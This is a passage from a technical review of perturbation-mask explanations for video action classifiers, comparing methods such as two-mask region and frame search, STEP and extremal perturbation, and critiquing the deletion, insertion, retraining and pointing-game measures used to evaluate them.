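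A small shift is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that the replacement creates few artifacts or that it leaves the evidence in place. A replacement that changed nothing would have a perfect score of 0 but would be useless for testing what the network needs. On UCF101, copying a frame may disturb MC3-18 so little because the network doesn't need motion to classify those videos. The shift is about 30 times as large for V-JEPA 2 on Something-Something V2, where removing motion is more likely to remove evidence.

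## Separate masks for regions and for frames

Wijayasingha's subsets show which frames are enough for a prediction, but not where in those frames the evidence lies. In *Disentangling Where and When*, Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026) proposed finding both the frames and the regions by optimising two masks together. The region mask has a value for every pixel of every frame, and the frame mask has one value per frame. Low values in the region mask blur pixels, while low values in the frame mask freeze frames, which removes motion but leaves the objects in view.

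The researchers' example is a kitchen robot that recognises "put down plate". If its classifier relies on how the plate looks, it will fail when a hand covers the plate. If it relies on the downward movement, it will fail when someone puts down something else. A single mask over the hand and the plate would look the same in both cases.

### Two edits to one clip

The classifiers in the experiments take eight frames of 224 by 224 pixels. The search first mixes each frame with one blurred copy of itself, according to the region mask. (The blur has a nominal width of 20 pixels, but its 31-pixel window reduces this to about 9.) It then replaces every frame whose frame-mask value is 0.5 or less with a copy of another edited frame. To choose the source for frame i, it gives every other frame j the weight

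w(i→j) ∝ exp(−(i − j)²/8) · m_j

where m_j is the frame-mask value of frame j, and copies the frame with the largest weight. In one clip that a network classified as "pour water", the mask kept only the fourth and seventh frames, in which a hand works the tap above a pot. The network then received five copies of the fourth frame followed by three of the seventh.

The printed formula doesn't guarantee that the source is the nearest kept frame, although Vasu and colleagues describe it that way. A frozen neighbour with a mask value of 0.45 gets a weight of 0.40, while a fully kept frame three places away gets 0.32. Both masks come from free parameters passed through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. The sigmoid becomes ten times steeper over the search's 500 steps, so intermediate values like 0.45 become rarer.

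Choosing a frame is a yes-or-no decision, which gives a gradient search nothing to follow. Raising a frame's value from 0.40 to 0.41 leaves it frozen, so the score doesn't change. The researchers use a straight-through estimator, which computes the score with the hard decision but the gradient with the soft value:

gate = hard(m) − constant(m) + m

For m = 0.4, the gate equals 0 − 0.4 + 0.4 = 0, so the frame is frozen. The first two terms are treated as constants when computing the gradient, so the gate's derivative with respect to m is 1, and the search can still adjust m according to whether keeping the frame would help. The method handles the choice of source frame in the same way.

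The gradient therefore comes from a blended clip that the classifier never receives. Vasu and colleagues prove that a hard replacement frame differs from its blended version by at most (1 − Δ)δ, where Δ is the gap between the two largest weights and δ is the largest difference between the chosen frame and any other candidate. They say in the main text that Δ approaches 1 as the sigmoid steepens, but correctly explain in the appendix that it need not. For example, with two fully kept frames at distances of one and two, the weights are 0.59 and 0.41, so the bound is still about 0.81δ. The approximation may lead the search to a worse mask, but it can't make the finished mask look better than it is, because the classifier always runs on the hard edit.

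### Keeping the two masks apart

The pixels of a frozen frame never reach the classifier, so highlighting them has no direct effect on the score. To stop the region mask M_a from marking them, the researchers penalise the average of M_a · (1 − M_m), where M_m is the frame mask.

The search can lower this penalty by removing the highlight or by keeping the frame, so the penalty also pushes the frame mask toward keeping frames. On 20 clips from Something-Something V2, the kept frames preserved 4% of predictions when the penalty's weight was 1 and 64% when it was 50.

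The penalty doesn't fully separate the masks. In the main results for Something-Something V2 with TSM, the region mask covers 22.8% of all pixels while the frame mask keeps 22.1% of the frames, so some of the highlighted pixels must lie in frozen frames.

The kitchen classifiers have separate outputs for the noun, such as "plate", and the verb, such as "put down". Vasu and colleagues intend the noun to guide the region mask and the verb to guide the frame mask. The search minimises −log p(noun) − log p(verb). The logarithm helps the search make progress when a probability is close to zero. At p = 0.001, the slope of p with respect to its raw score is about 0.001, while the slope of log p is 0.999.

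Both probabilities come from the same edited clip, so each term in the sum can affect both masks. The researchers measured this effect on 200 clips. At the end of the search, the verb's gradient on the region mask was typically 0.85 times as large as the noun's, and the noun's gradient on the frame mask was typically 1.23 times as large as the verb's. The frame mask may therefore keep a frame because it shows the plate clearly. Replacing the two objectives with a blended one on 50 clips raised the deletion score from 0.128 to 0.152 for regions and from 0.234 to 0.285 for frames (lower is better). The split helps, but "where" and "when" only label the two kinds of edit and don't prove that the network processes appearance and motion separately.

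The labels of Something-Something V2 don't divide into nouns and verbs, so the researchers use optical flow instead. They add a penalty of 1 − cos(M_m, φ), where φ lists the amount of movement in each frame and the cosine measures how closely M_m and φ agree in pattern. This builds in the assumption that frames with more movement matter more. It also favours keeping many frames. If all eight frames have equal movement, keeping two of them gives a cosine of 0.5, and keeping all eight gives 1. On 50 clips, adding the flow term increased the share of frames kept from 37.7% to 67.1%.

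### A limit on area instead of a target

The sorted area loss of Fong and colleagues penalises a mask for being smaller than its target as well as for being larger. Vasu and colleagues penalise only the excess:

L(m) = (1/N) · Σ max(0, mᵢ − tᵢ)²

where N is the number of mask values, the mᵢ are those values in sorted order and the tᵢ are the zeros and ones of the target. Take ten pixels with room for two, as before. The table leaves out the factor 1/N.

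| Mask | Symmetric loss | One-sided loss |
|---|---|---|
| The mixed mask from the earlier example | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 everywhere | 1.60 | 0.32 |
| Two pixels at 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One pixel at 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Empty | 2 | 0 |

If one pixel is enough for the prediction, the symmetric loss still favours adding a second, whatever that pixel shows. A short calculation gives the general result. Let gₖ be the derivative of the prediction loss with respect to pixel k, and λ the weight of the area loss. When the search settles at a mask with all its values strictly between 0 and 1, the two gradients cancel at every pixel:

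gₖ + (2λ/N)(mₖ − tₖ) = 0

Averaging mₖ − tₖ over all pixels gives the difference between the mask's area, A, and its budget, v:

A − v = −(1/2λ) · Σ gₖ

If the gradient of the prediction loss has a length of at most L, then |Σ gₖ| is at most L√N, so

|A − v| ≤ L√N / (2λ)

A larger λ therefore forces the area towards v. When the mask already holds all the evidence, every gₖ is zero and the area equals the budget exactly, so the rest of the mask covers irrelevant pixels.

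The one-sided loss has no gradient below the budget, so a small mask that is sufficient for the classification can stay small. But the loss also doesn't penalise larger masks within the budget, so a mask with one pixel at 1 and a mask with two both have zero loss, even if the second pixel is irrelevant. The loss doesn't require the kept values to reach 1, so the steepening sigmoid has to make the mask nearly binary.

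Much of the pressure towards small masks may come from starting every parameter at −1. The sigmoid first maps this value to 0.27. If the score never moves a parameter, the steeper sigmoid at the end maps the same −1 to 0.00005. Pixels are therefore removed by default, whereas Fong and colleagues start with every pixel kept. The experiments don't separate the effect of this start from that of the one-sided loss.

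One-sided limits are older than this method. Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, trained a network to produce masks for images and used sorted targets to set both a minimum and a maximum area. Between the two limits the bounds add no penalty, so they separately penalized the mask's average value to make it shrink. That brings back a trade-off between size and score, much like the one in the 2017 objective.

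One drawback of the two-mask method is that a user would have to tune its weights again for each new dataset, and the size of the resulting mask depends partly on those weights. Vasu and colleagues tuned them on held-out clips, using 100 trials to look for low deletion scores and high insertion scores. The tuned weight on region area was 13.85 for EPIC-Kitchens and 0.133 for Something-Something V2, about a hundredfold difference.

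### Whether the older masks had to be so large

Vasu and colleagues say that their masks are roughly five times sparser than those of the strongest baseline. With TSM, extremal perturbation kept 50.4% of the pixels on EPIC-Kitchens, 50.6% on EGTEA Gaze+ (also first-person cooking videos) and 52.0% on Something-Something V2. These similar figures suggest a budget of half the pixels. The appendix gives the budgets for the two-mask method but not for the baselines.

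Sweeping the area would have produced smaller masks, because the user sets their size. Fong and colleagues started their sweep at 5%, and Li and colleagues illustrated both STEP and EP-3D with masks that keep 10% of the clip. The comparison therefore doesn't show that extremal perturbation needs half of a video.

It is less clear whether smaller masks would have preserved the predictions. On EPIC-Kitchens, the 50.4% masks preserved the network's prediction in 58% of clips, while the new region masks did so in 97% with a fifth of the pixels. This favours the new method but also raises doubts about how well the baseline search worked. In Li and colleagues' tests on kitchen clips, R(2+1)D needed far less than half of the video, although its predictions were often weak.

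An oversized mask can also worsen the deletion score. Suppose the evidence covers a tenth of the clip and confidence falls in proportion to the evidence removed. A binary mask that keeps only that tenth gives a deletion score of 0.05. If the mask keeps half the clip, the evidence and the surplus have equal rank, so the evidence disappears gradually over the first half of the test and the score is 0.25. Part of the new method's lead may therefore come from the baseline's budget.

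A sweep takes longer. With TSM on the kitchen clips, one search takes 10.3 seconds for extremal perturbation, 11.4 for STEP and 11.7 for the two-mask method. A sweep of six areas would take about 62 seconds with extremal perturbation. Processing eight clips together reduces the two-mask method's time to about 2 seconds per clip.

The new method's budget also differed between datasets. On EPIC-Kitchens it was 20% of pixels, and the masks used 10.3%, about half the budget. On EGTEA Gaze+ it was 53%, and the masks used 12.4%, about a quarter of the budget. The paper, however, describes the masks as roughly five times smaller than the budget in both cases.

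### Results on kitchen videos

The table gives the deletion score for regions and the percentage of pixels kept, all with TSM. The tests used 9,385 clips from EPIC-Kitchens, 400 from EGTEA Gaze+ and 200 from Something-Something V2. "Single mask" is the new method without the frame mask.

| Method | EPIC, deletion | EPIC, pixels | EGTEA, deletion | EGTEA, pixels | Something, deletion | Something, pixels |
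|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal perturbation | 0.18 | 50.4 | 0.43 | 50.6 | 0.14 | 52.0 |
| Extremal perturbation with a frame mask | 0.15 | 50.0 | 0.41 | 50.5 | 0.08 | 52.0 |
| STEP | 0.23 | 66.1 | 0.51 | 56.4 | 0.17 | 78.9 |
| Single mask | 0.22 | 21.1 | 0.43 | 20.2 | 0.18 | 51.1 |
| Two masks | 0.10 | 10.3 | 0.27 | 12.4 | 0.11 | 22.8 |

On both kitchen collections, the two masks have the lowest deletion scores and the smallest regions. The frame mask also does well on both. On EPIC-Kitchens, it keeps 24.5% of the frames, about two of eight, and those frames preserve the prediction in 98% of clips. Freezing frames in the order given by the mask yields a deletion score of 0.21, compared with 0.50 for extremal perturbation with a frame mask.

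The highlighted regions are small partly because many frames are frozen. If all the highlighted pixels on EPIC-Kitchens lie in kept frames, they cover about 42% of the area of those frames (10.3 divided by 24.5). The gain over the older masks therefore comes mostly from keeping fewer frames.

When the components were added to STEP one at a time on EGTEA Gaze+, the one-sided area loss lowered the deletion score for regions from 0.56 to 0.52, the penalty on highlighting frozen frames then lowered it to 0.21, and hard frame selection lowered it to 0.16. Most of the improvement came from the penalty, although the one-sided loss is the simplest change to add to an older method.

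### Where the frame mask fails

The results are weakest on Something-Something V2, where order and movement matter most. The frame mask keeps 22.1% of the frames, fewer than two on average, and those frames preserve TSM's prediction in only 13% of clips. With TimeSformer, a video transformer, the prediction is preserved in 41%. Extremal perturbation with a frame mask reaches 55% on TSM, but it keeps 64% of the frames.

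Two frames may be too few to recognize an action that depends on a whole movement. But the deletion score for frames is 0.11, the best of any method with TSM, because freezing the selected frames destroys the prediction. The selected frames are necessary for the prediction but not sufficient.

The 13% may also depend on the settings. In the flow experiment, the method kept 67.1% of the frames in 50 clips from the same collection, with the same network and flow weight, and preserved 46.5% of the predictions. The choice of clips probably doesn't explain so large a difference from 22.1% and 13%, and the paper gives no other explanation. Anyone applying the method to a classifier with a single output should check how many predictions the kept frames preserve before interpreting the mask.

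Using only eight frames also limits what the frame mask can locate. In a four-second clip, the frames are half a second apart, so a quick movement may fall between two of them. Vasu and colleagues say the method doesn't suit interactions lasting longer than eight frames, or actions that depend on sound, gaze or events outside the picture.

### The "wash" audit

The researchers also used the frame mask to look for shortcuts. They grouped 200 clips from EGTEA Gaze+ by predicted verb and looked for verbs where the mask kept few frames and the classifier's confidence was high. For "wash", the mask kept an average of 0.8 of the eight frames, and confidence was about 90%. They suggest that the network may recognise washing from the sink and running water instead of the movement.

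This average comes from only five clips, which kept four frames in total, so at least one clip kept none. With no kept frame to copy, each frame in that clip takes its content, under the printed formula, from the frame with the largest weight, often a neighbour. The edited clip can then still contain several different frames and some motion. It is also unclear from the paper whether the 90% confidence was measured on the original clips or the edited ones.

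Vasu and colleagues present the result as a hypothesis and propose a suitable test: replace every frame of the clip with its most informative frame and see whether the classifier still predicts "wash". They don't report running it. The test needs one classifier run per clip, so it would be easy to extend to every "wash" clip in the collection.

### Generating an altered video

A mask can only remove parts of a clip. Another approach is to generate a realistic video in which something different happens, and look for the change that alters the prediction. *Back to the Feature* (Wang, Che and colleagues, 2025) does this with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a video step by step. The method gives the model the first frame of the original clip and finds noise that approximately reproduces the clip, then adjusts that noise until the classifier predicts a chosen class. A penalty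 keeps the colours and textures close to the original.

The method can change motion directly. Wang and colleagues made clips of a shape moving up, down, left or right, so that the class can't be identified from a single frame. Their search turned downward movement into movement in each of the other directions, and it reached the chosen class 97% of the time across their tests on these clips. A mask could show that the moving shape mattered, but not that the direction of movement mattered.

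The researchers also found a shortcut in a classifier of 60 human actions. The videos generated for "kicking" consistently showed someone stepping backwards, with no kick. In many of the training videos for this class, one person kicks while another steps back to dodge. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the "wash" audit because the training videos could explain the result, though running the classifier on real videos of people stepping back would test for the shortcut more directly.

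One four-second video takes about two hours on an A100 graphics card. *LD-ViCE* (Varshney, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) is much faster, taking 7 or 8 seconds for a heart ultrasound clip. It adds some noise to the original clip and uses the classifier's gradient to guide the noise's removal. Wang and colleagues argue that starting from a partly noised clip mostly changes local texture and is poorly suited to changing movement. When they tried a version of that approach on the moving shapes, it changed every prediction but produced much less realistic videos.

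Generated videos can also contain adversarial patterns. Varshney and colleagues optionally restore the original pixels wherever the classifier's guidance changed the video only slightly. On videos of facial expressions, this lowered the share of successful changes from 100% to 79%. In about a fifth of the videos, then, the new prediction depended partly on the faint changes this removed, and a visible change of expression may not be what changed the classifier's output.

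## Judging a video explanation when the measures disagree

STEP does well in Li and colleagues' tests and poorly in Vasu and colleagues', partly because the two groups rely on opposite measures. Li and colleagues found deletion scores unreliable and compared methods by insertion. Vasu and colleagues argue that insertion favours large masks, and use deletion as their main measure. Each group's choice suits its own method. Vasu and colleagues publish both scores, but Li and colleagues leave out STEP's deletion scores, so readers can't check how the choice of measure affected the comparison.

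### The case against deletion

Li and colleagues checked the measures on random maps, Grad-CAM and four gradient-based methods. They removed small squares or irregular patches from the clips and filled the gaps with the average of the training data. On average, removing pixels in random order lowered the class probability faster than removing them in Grad-CAM's order. In one clip with a fifth of the pixels removed, a person could recognise the randomly damaged version more easily, but the network gave it the lower probability. The researchers conclude that scattered holes act as an adversarial input.

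Their objection is convincing when deletion leaves scattered holes of a constant colour. Vasu and colleagues instead blur regions and freeze frames, which may cause less of this damage, but neither group tested the other's version of deletion.

To compare measures, Li and colleagues calculate a reliability value:

α = Σ w_p·w_q·ρ(p,q) / Σ w_p·w_q

Both sums run over all pairs of clips. For clips p and q, ρ(p,q) is the rank correlation between the measure's rankings of the attribution methods on the two clips. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The weight w_p is the share of methods that beat a random map on clip p. The formula is based on two axioms: a reasonable method's map is better than a random one, and methods rank in the same order on every clip.

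Suppose all five methods beat the random map on clip 1, four do on clip 2 and one does on clip 3. The clips' weights are then 1, 0.8 and 0.2. If the rank correlations are 0.9 for clips 1 and 2, −0.3 for clips 1 and 3, and 0.1 for clips 2 and 3, their plain average is 0.23. The weighted value, α, is 0.58, because clip 3 has little weight.

Dividing by the weights cancels them out when they are all equal. If only one of the five methods beat the random map on each clip, every weight would be 0.2, and α would be the same as if all five had beaten it on every clip. A measure can therefore violate the first axiom on every clip without any penalty.

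The first axiom also assumes part of what the test should find out, since a method with a sound theory can still produce bad maps. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) tested attribution methods on 300 instructional videos with labelled steps, using VideoMamba, a network that reads a clip as one long sequence and updates a memory as it goes. With the middle-sized version of the network, Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, placed its peak inside the labelled step in 17.7% of clips, compared with 44.3% for random maps. Its peak fell on the first frame in 71.7% of clips. A measure that ranked Layer-CAM below random maps here could well be right.

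The second axiom is doubtful too. A coarse map may suit a clip with a static scene and fail on one with a small moving object, so a good measure could rank the methods differently on the two. A measure can also easily be consistent without measuring anything relevant. If maps were scored only by their smoothness, without running the network, random maps would come last on every clip, and α would be 1 if the other methods also kept the same order of smoothness on every clip.

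*Back to the Baseline* found a similar problem in tests on still pictures. Changing the fill altered the ranking of methods much less for insertion than for deletion. But about 80% of the insertion score came from pictures far outside the network's normal range, so insertion mostly measured how the network reacts to such pictures. About 80% of the deletion score came from fairly ordinary pictures.

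The fill matters even for a linear classifier. Setting a pixel to zero changes the score by the pixel's weight times its value, while adding random noise changes it by an amount that depends on the weight but not the value. No single ranking of the pixels can therefore be best for both fills.

### STEP's insertion scores

Li and colleagues used the training average as the background for insertion too, although STEP uses blur when searching for its masks. The table gives the scores for adding squares, where higher is better. SmoothGrad-Squared averages squared gradients over noisy copies of the clip.

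| Method | UCF101-24, R(2+1)D | UCF101-24, LSTM | EPIC-Object, R(2+1)D | EPIC-Object, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| XRAI | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Excitation backprop | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| STEP | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

STEP leads clearly only on UCF101-24 with R(2+1)D. With irregular patches, that lead shrinks to 0.01 (0.74 against 0.73 for SmoothGrad-Squared), but STEP also comes first on EPIC-Object with the LSTM network, at 0.49. All the methods do far better than a random order, but on the LSTM network the best ones score too close together for the test to separate them.

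### Whether insertion rewards size

Vasu and colleagues support their preference for deletion with two propositions about a pair of nearly binary masks. The smaller mask (area a₁) lies inside the larger one (area a₂), and both rank their shared pixels in the same order. Showing more of a mask never lowers the network's confidence, and pixels outside the mask add nothing until the whole clip is visible.

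The proposition on insertion says that if the larger mask's extra pixels raise the confidence at a rate of at least σ per unit of area, its insertion score is higher by at least

½σ(a₂ − a₁)²

The proposition on deletion implies that the two deletion scores are equal if removing the smaller mask's pixels already lowers the confidence to its value on the fully blurred clip.

For example, one mask might cover 10% of a clip, and a larger mask might cover the same 10% plus another 20%. Showing the shared 10% raises the confidence steadily from 0 to 0.6, and showing the other 20% as well raises it steadily to 0.8, so σ is 1. Removing the shared 10% from the full clip lowers the confidence steadily from its original 0.9 to 0.

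| | Mask of 10% | Mask of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence with the mask fully shown | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Insertion score | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Deletion score | 0.045 | 0.045 |

The insertion scores differ by 0.16, but the formula guarantees a difference of only 0.02. It leaves out the other 0.14, which builds up after the larger mask is fully shown, when that mask's curve stays 0.2 higher over the remaining 70% of the clip.

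The paper's main text calls the guaranteed margin linear in the area gap, although the formula squares the gap. If the larger mask covered 20% instead of 30%, the guaranteed margin would fall to a quarter, from 0.02 to 0.005. The actual difference would fall to about half, from 0.16 to 0.085, so "linear" roughly describes the actual difference in this example but is wrong for the guaranteed margin.

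The conditions weaken the argument more than this slip does. The larger mask scores higher because its extra pixels contain evidence that the smaller mask missed. If those pixels added nothing, σ would be 0 and there would be no guaranteed advantage. The propositions also require the smaller mask's curve to stay flat while the rest of the clip appears, even though the rest includes those pixels. If their effect instead built up gradually, the smaller mask would score 0.66 and the difference would shrink to 0.07.

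To score well on deletion, both masks must rank the core evidence first. A binary mask doesn't rank its pixels, so deletion can penalise it for being large, as in the earlier example of a mask that kept half the clip. This favours methods that produce small masks.

Vasu and colleagues also used artificial masks to test how mask size affects the scores. They took a fixed share of each mask's pixels from the top of a gradient map and chose the rest at random, then enlarged the masks from 5% to 60% of the clip. Insertion scores rose by 16% when a tenth of the pixels came from the gradient map and by 61% when nine tenths did. Deletion scores improved by 9 to 12%. Insertion is more sensitive to size, but the enlarged masks also held twelve times as many pixels from the gradient map, which may explain part of the gain.

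The results for real masks don't follow size either. These are the insertion scores for regions on EGTEA Gaze+ with TSM:

| Method | Pixels kept | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|
| Two masks | 12.4% | 0.75 |
| Single mask | 20.2% | 0.81 |
| Extremal perturbation | 50.6% | 0.70 |
| STEP | 56.4% | 0.70 |

The single mask beats the two masks with more pixels, as Vasu and colleagues would expect, but it also beats two methods that keep more than twice as many. Size alone can't explain this order. (The lead of the two masks over STEP is uncertain, because a paired comparison in the appendix puts it at only 0.006.)

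### What each direction can miss

The measures can disagree for a simpler reason, which the two toy classifiers from the discussion of still images illustrate. Out of ten patches, one classifier needs either A or B, and the other needs both. Suppose one mask marks only A, another marks A and then B, and the test takes the remaining patches in random order. The table gives the average output over the ten steps.

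| Classifier and measure | Mask with A | Mask with A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Either patch is enough, insertion | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Either patch is enough, deletion | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Both patches are needed, insertion | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Both patches are needed, deletion | 0 | 0 |

Discarding either measure is risky because insertion doesn't reveal when a mask has left out an alternative, and deletion doesn't reveal when it has left out a necessary partner. The risk is greater for video, where neighbouring frames are often alternatives and the two ends of a movement are often partners.

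*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) prefers deletion because the first few pixels contribute disproportionately to the insertion score. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that a high insertion score shows sufficiency only for the sequence of pictures tested.

### Retraining on the selected pixels

Another way to reduce the problem of strange inputs is to train a new network on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed two such tests in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. One removes the pixels a method ranks highest and retrains the network, so a large drop in accuracy indicates a good ranking. The other keeps only those pixels, so a small drop indicates a good ranking.

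Li and colleagues ran the second test on UCF101-24 with R(2+1)D, keeping between 5% and 90% of the pixels. With 5% or 10% kept, networks trained on STEP's selections were clearly more accurate than those trained on any other method's. STEP stayed ahead at 30% and above, but Grad-CAM came closer.

Hooker and colleagues thought the keeping test distinguished methods poorly, because all the methods they tried scored about the same on it. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) defend the keeping test in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*. They argue that the removal test is too strict, because a network need not use every informative pixel in its training data. Even if an explanation correctly marks the pixels the network uses, a retrained network can still learn from the pixels left behind, so the explanation scores badly. Keeping the marked pixels avoids this problem.

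The keeping test also has a weakness. If each map explains the correct class, the new network can learn to infer the label from the shape and position of the kept region. Training another network on the masks alone would measure how much they reveal about the label. The new network may also use the kept pixels differently from the original. Cai and colleagues reduce this second problem by retraining only the final classification layer, so the network still extracts the same features. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining.

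### The limits of labelled boxes

The pointing game avoids the choice between insertion and deletion, but its boxes record what people consider relevant. In UCF101-24, that is the person performing the action. Li and colleagues found that for a basketball clip, STEP's smallest masks could end up on the backboard instead of the player. If the network recognises basketball by the backboard, this mask is correct, but the pointing game counts it as a miss. A mask on the player would count as a hit even if the network did not use the player. STEP's lead in the pointing game therefore shows that its maps agree better with the annotators, but it is weaker evidence that they show what the network uses.

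Boxes also tend to lie near the middle of the frame. On 300 clips from Something-Something V2, Trędowicz and colleagues found that always pointing at the centre scored 0.70, the same as Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank input and the real one. A random map scored 0.44.

Two measures based on the same boxes can also rank methods differently. On those clips, a method called MambaLRP placed its highest point inside a box more often than READ, the method that Trędowicz and colleagues propose (0.90 against 0.81). But READ placed a larger share of its positive values inside the boxes (0.86 against 0.81).

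### A procedure for comparing explanations

Sarpong and Commey cite earlier evidence that measures of faithfulness often correlate weakly with one another, and recommend reporting the disagreements. For video, a practitioner could proceed as follows:

1. **Match the areas.** Give every method the same budgets, such as 5, 10 and 20% of the pixels, and cut heat maps off at the same shares. If a method also selects frames, match the number of frames too. Check the areas of the finished masks, because a method may use less than its budget.
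2. **Report insertion and deletion separately.** Trędowicz and colleagues subtract one from the other to rank methods, but also plot both curves. For regions within frames on Something-Something V2, READ and Integrated Gradients have similar insertion scores, and READ's advantage comes from deletion. The difference alone would hide this.
3. **Repeat the test with another perturbation.** *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses two because the scores depend on this choice. When Trędowicz and colleagues weakened one of READ's processing steps, its combined score for regions and frames on the Kinetics-400 videos rose if the test filled the gaps with an average colour, but fell if the test dropped the missing patches from the input. For video, compare blurring with frame freezing as well, since they remove different evidence.
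4. **Include random masks.** They should have the same area and smoothness as the real ones, because scattered pixels do extra damage during deletion. Add a fixed mask at the centre of the frame, and one at the start of the clip to expose a bias towards early frames.
5. **Test on a model whose evidence is known by construction.** Write a simple classifier whose output depends only on a marker at a known place and time. Make one version with two markers where either is enough, and another where both are necessary. For motion, let the output depend only on the direction in which a shape moves. If a measure ranks a wrong mask above the planted evidence, don't use it to choose between explanations of a real network that may rely on the same kind of evidence.
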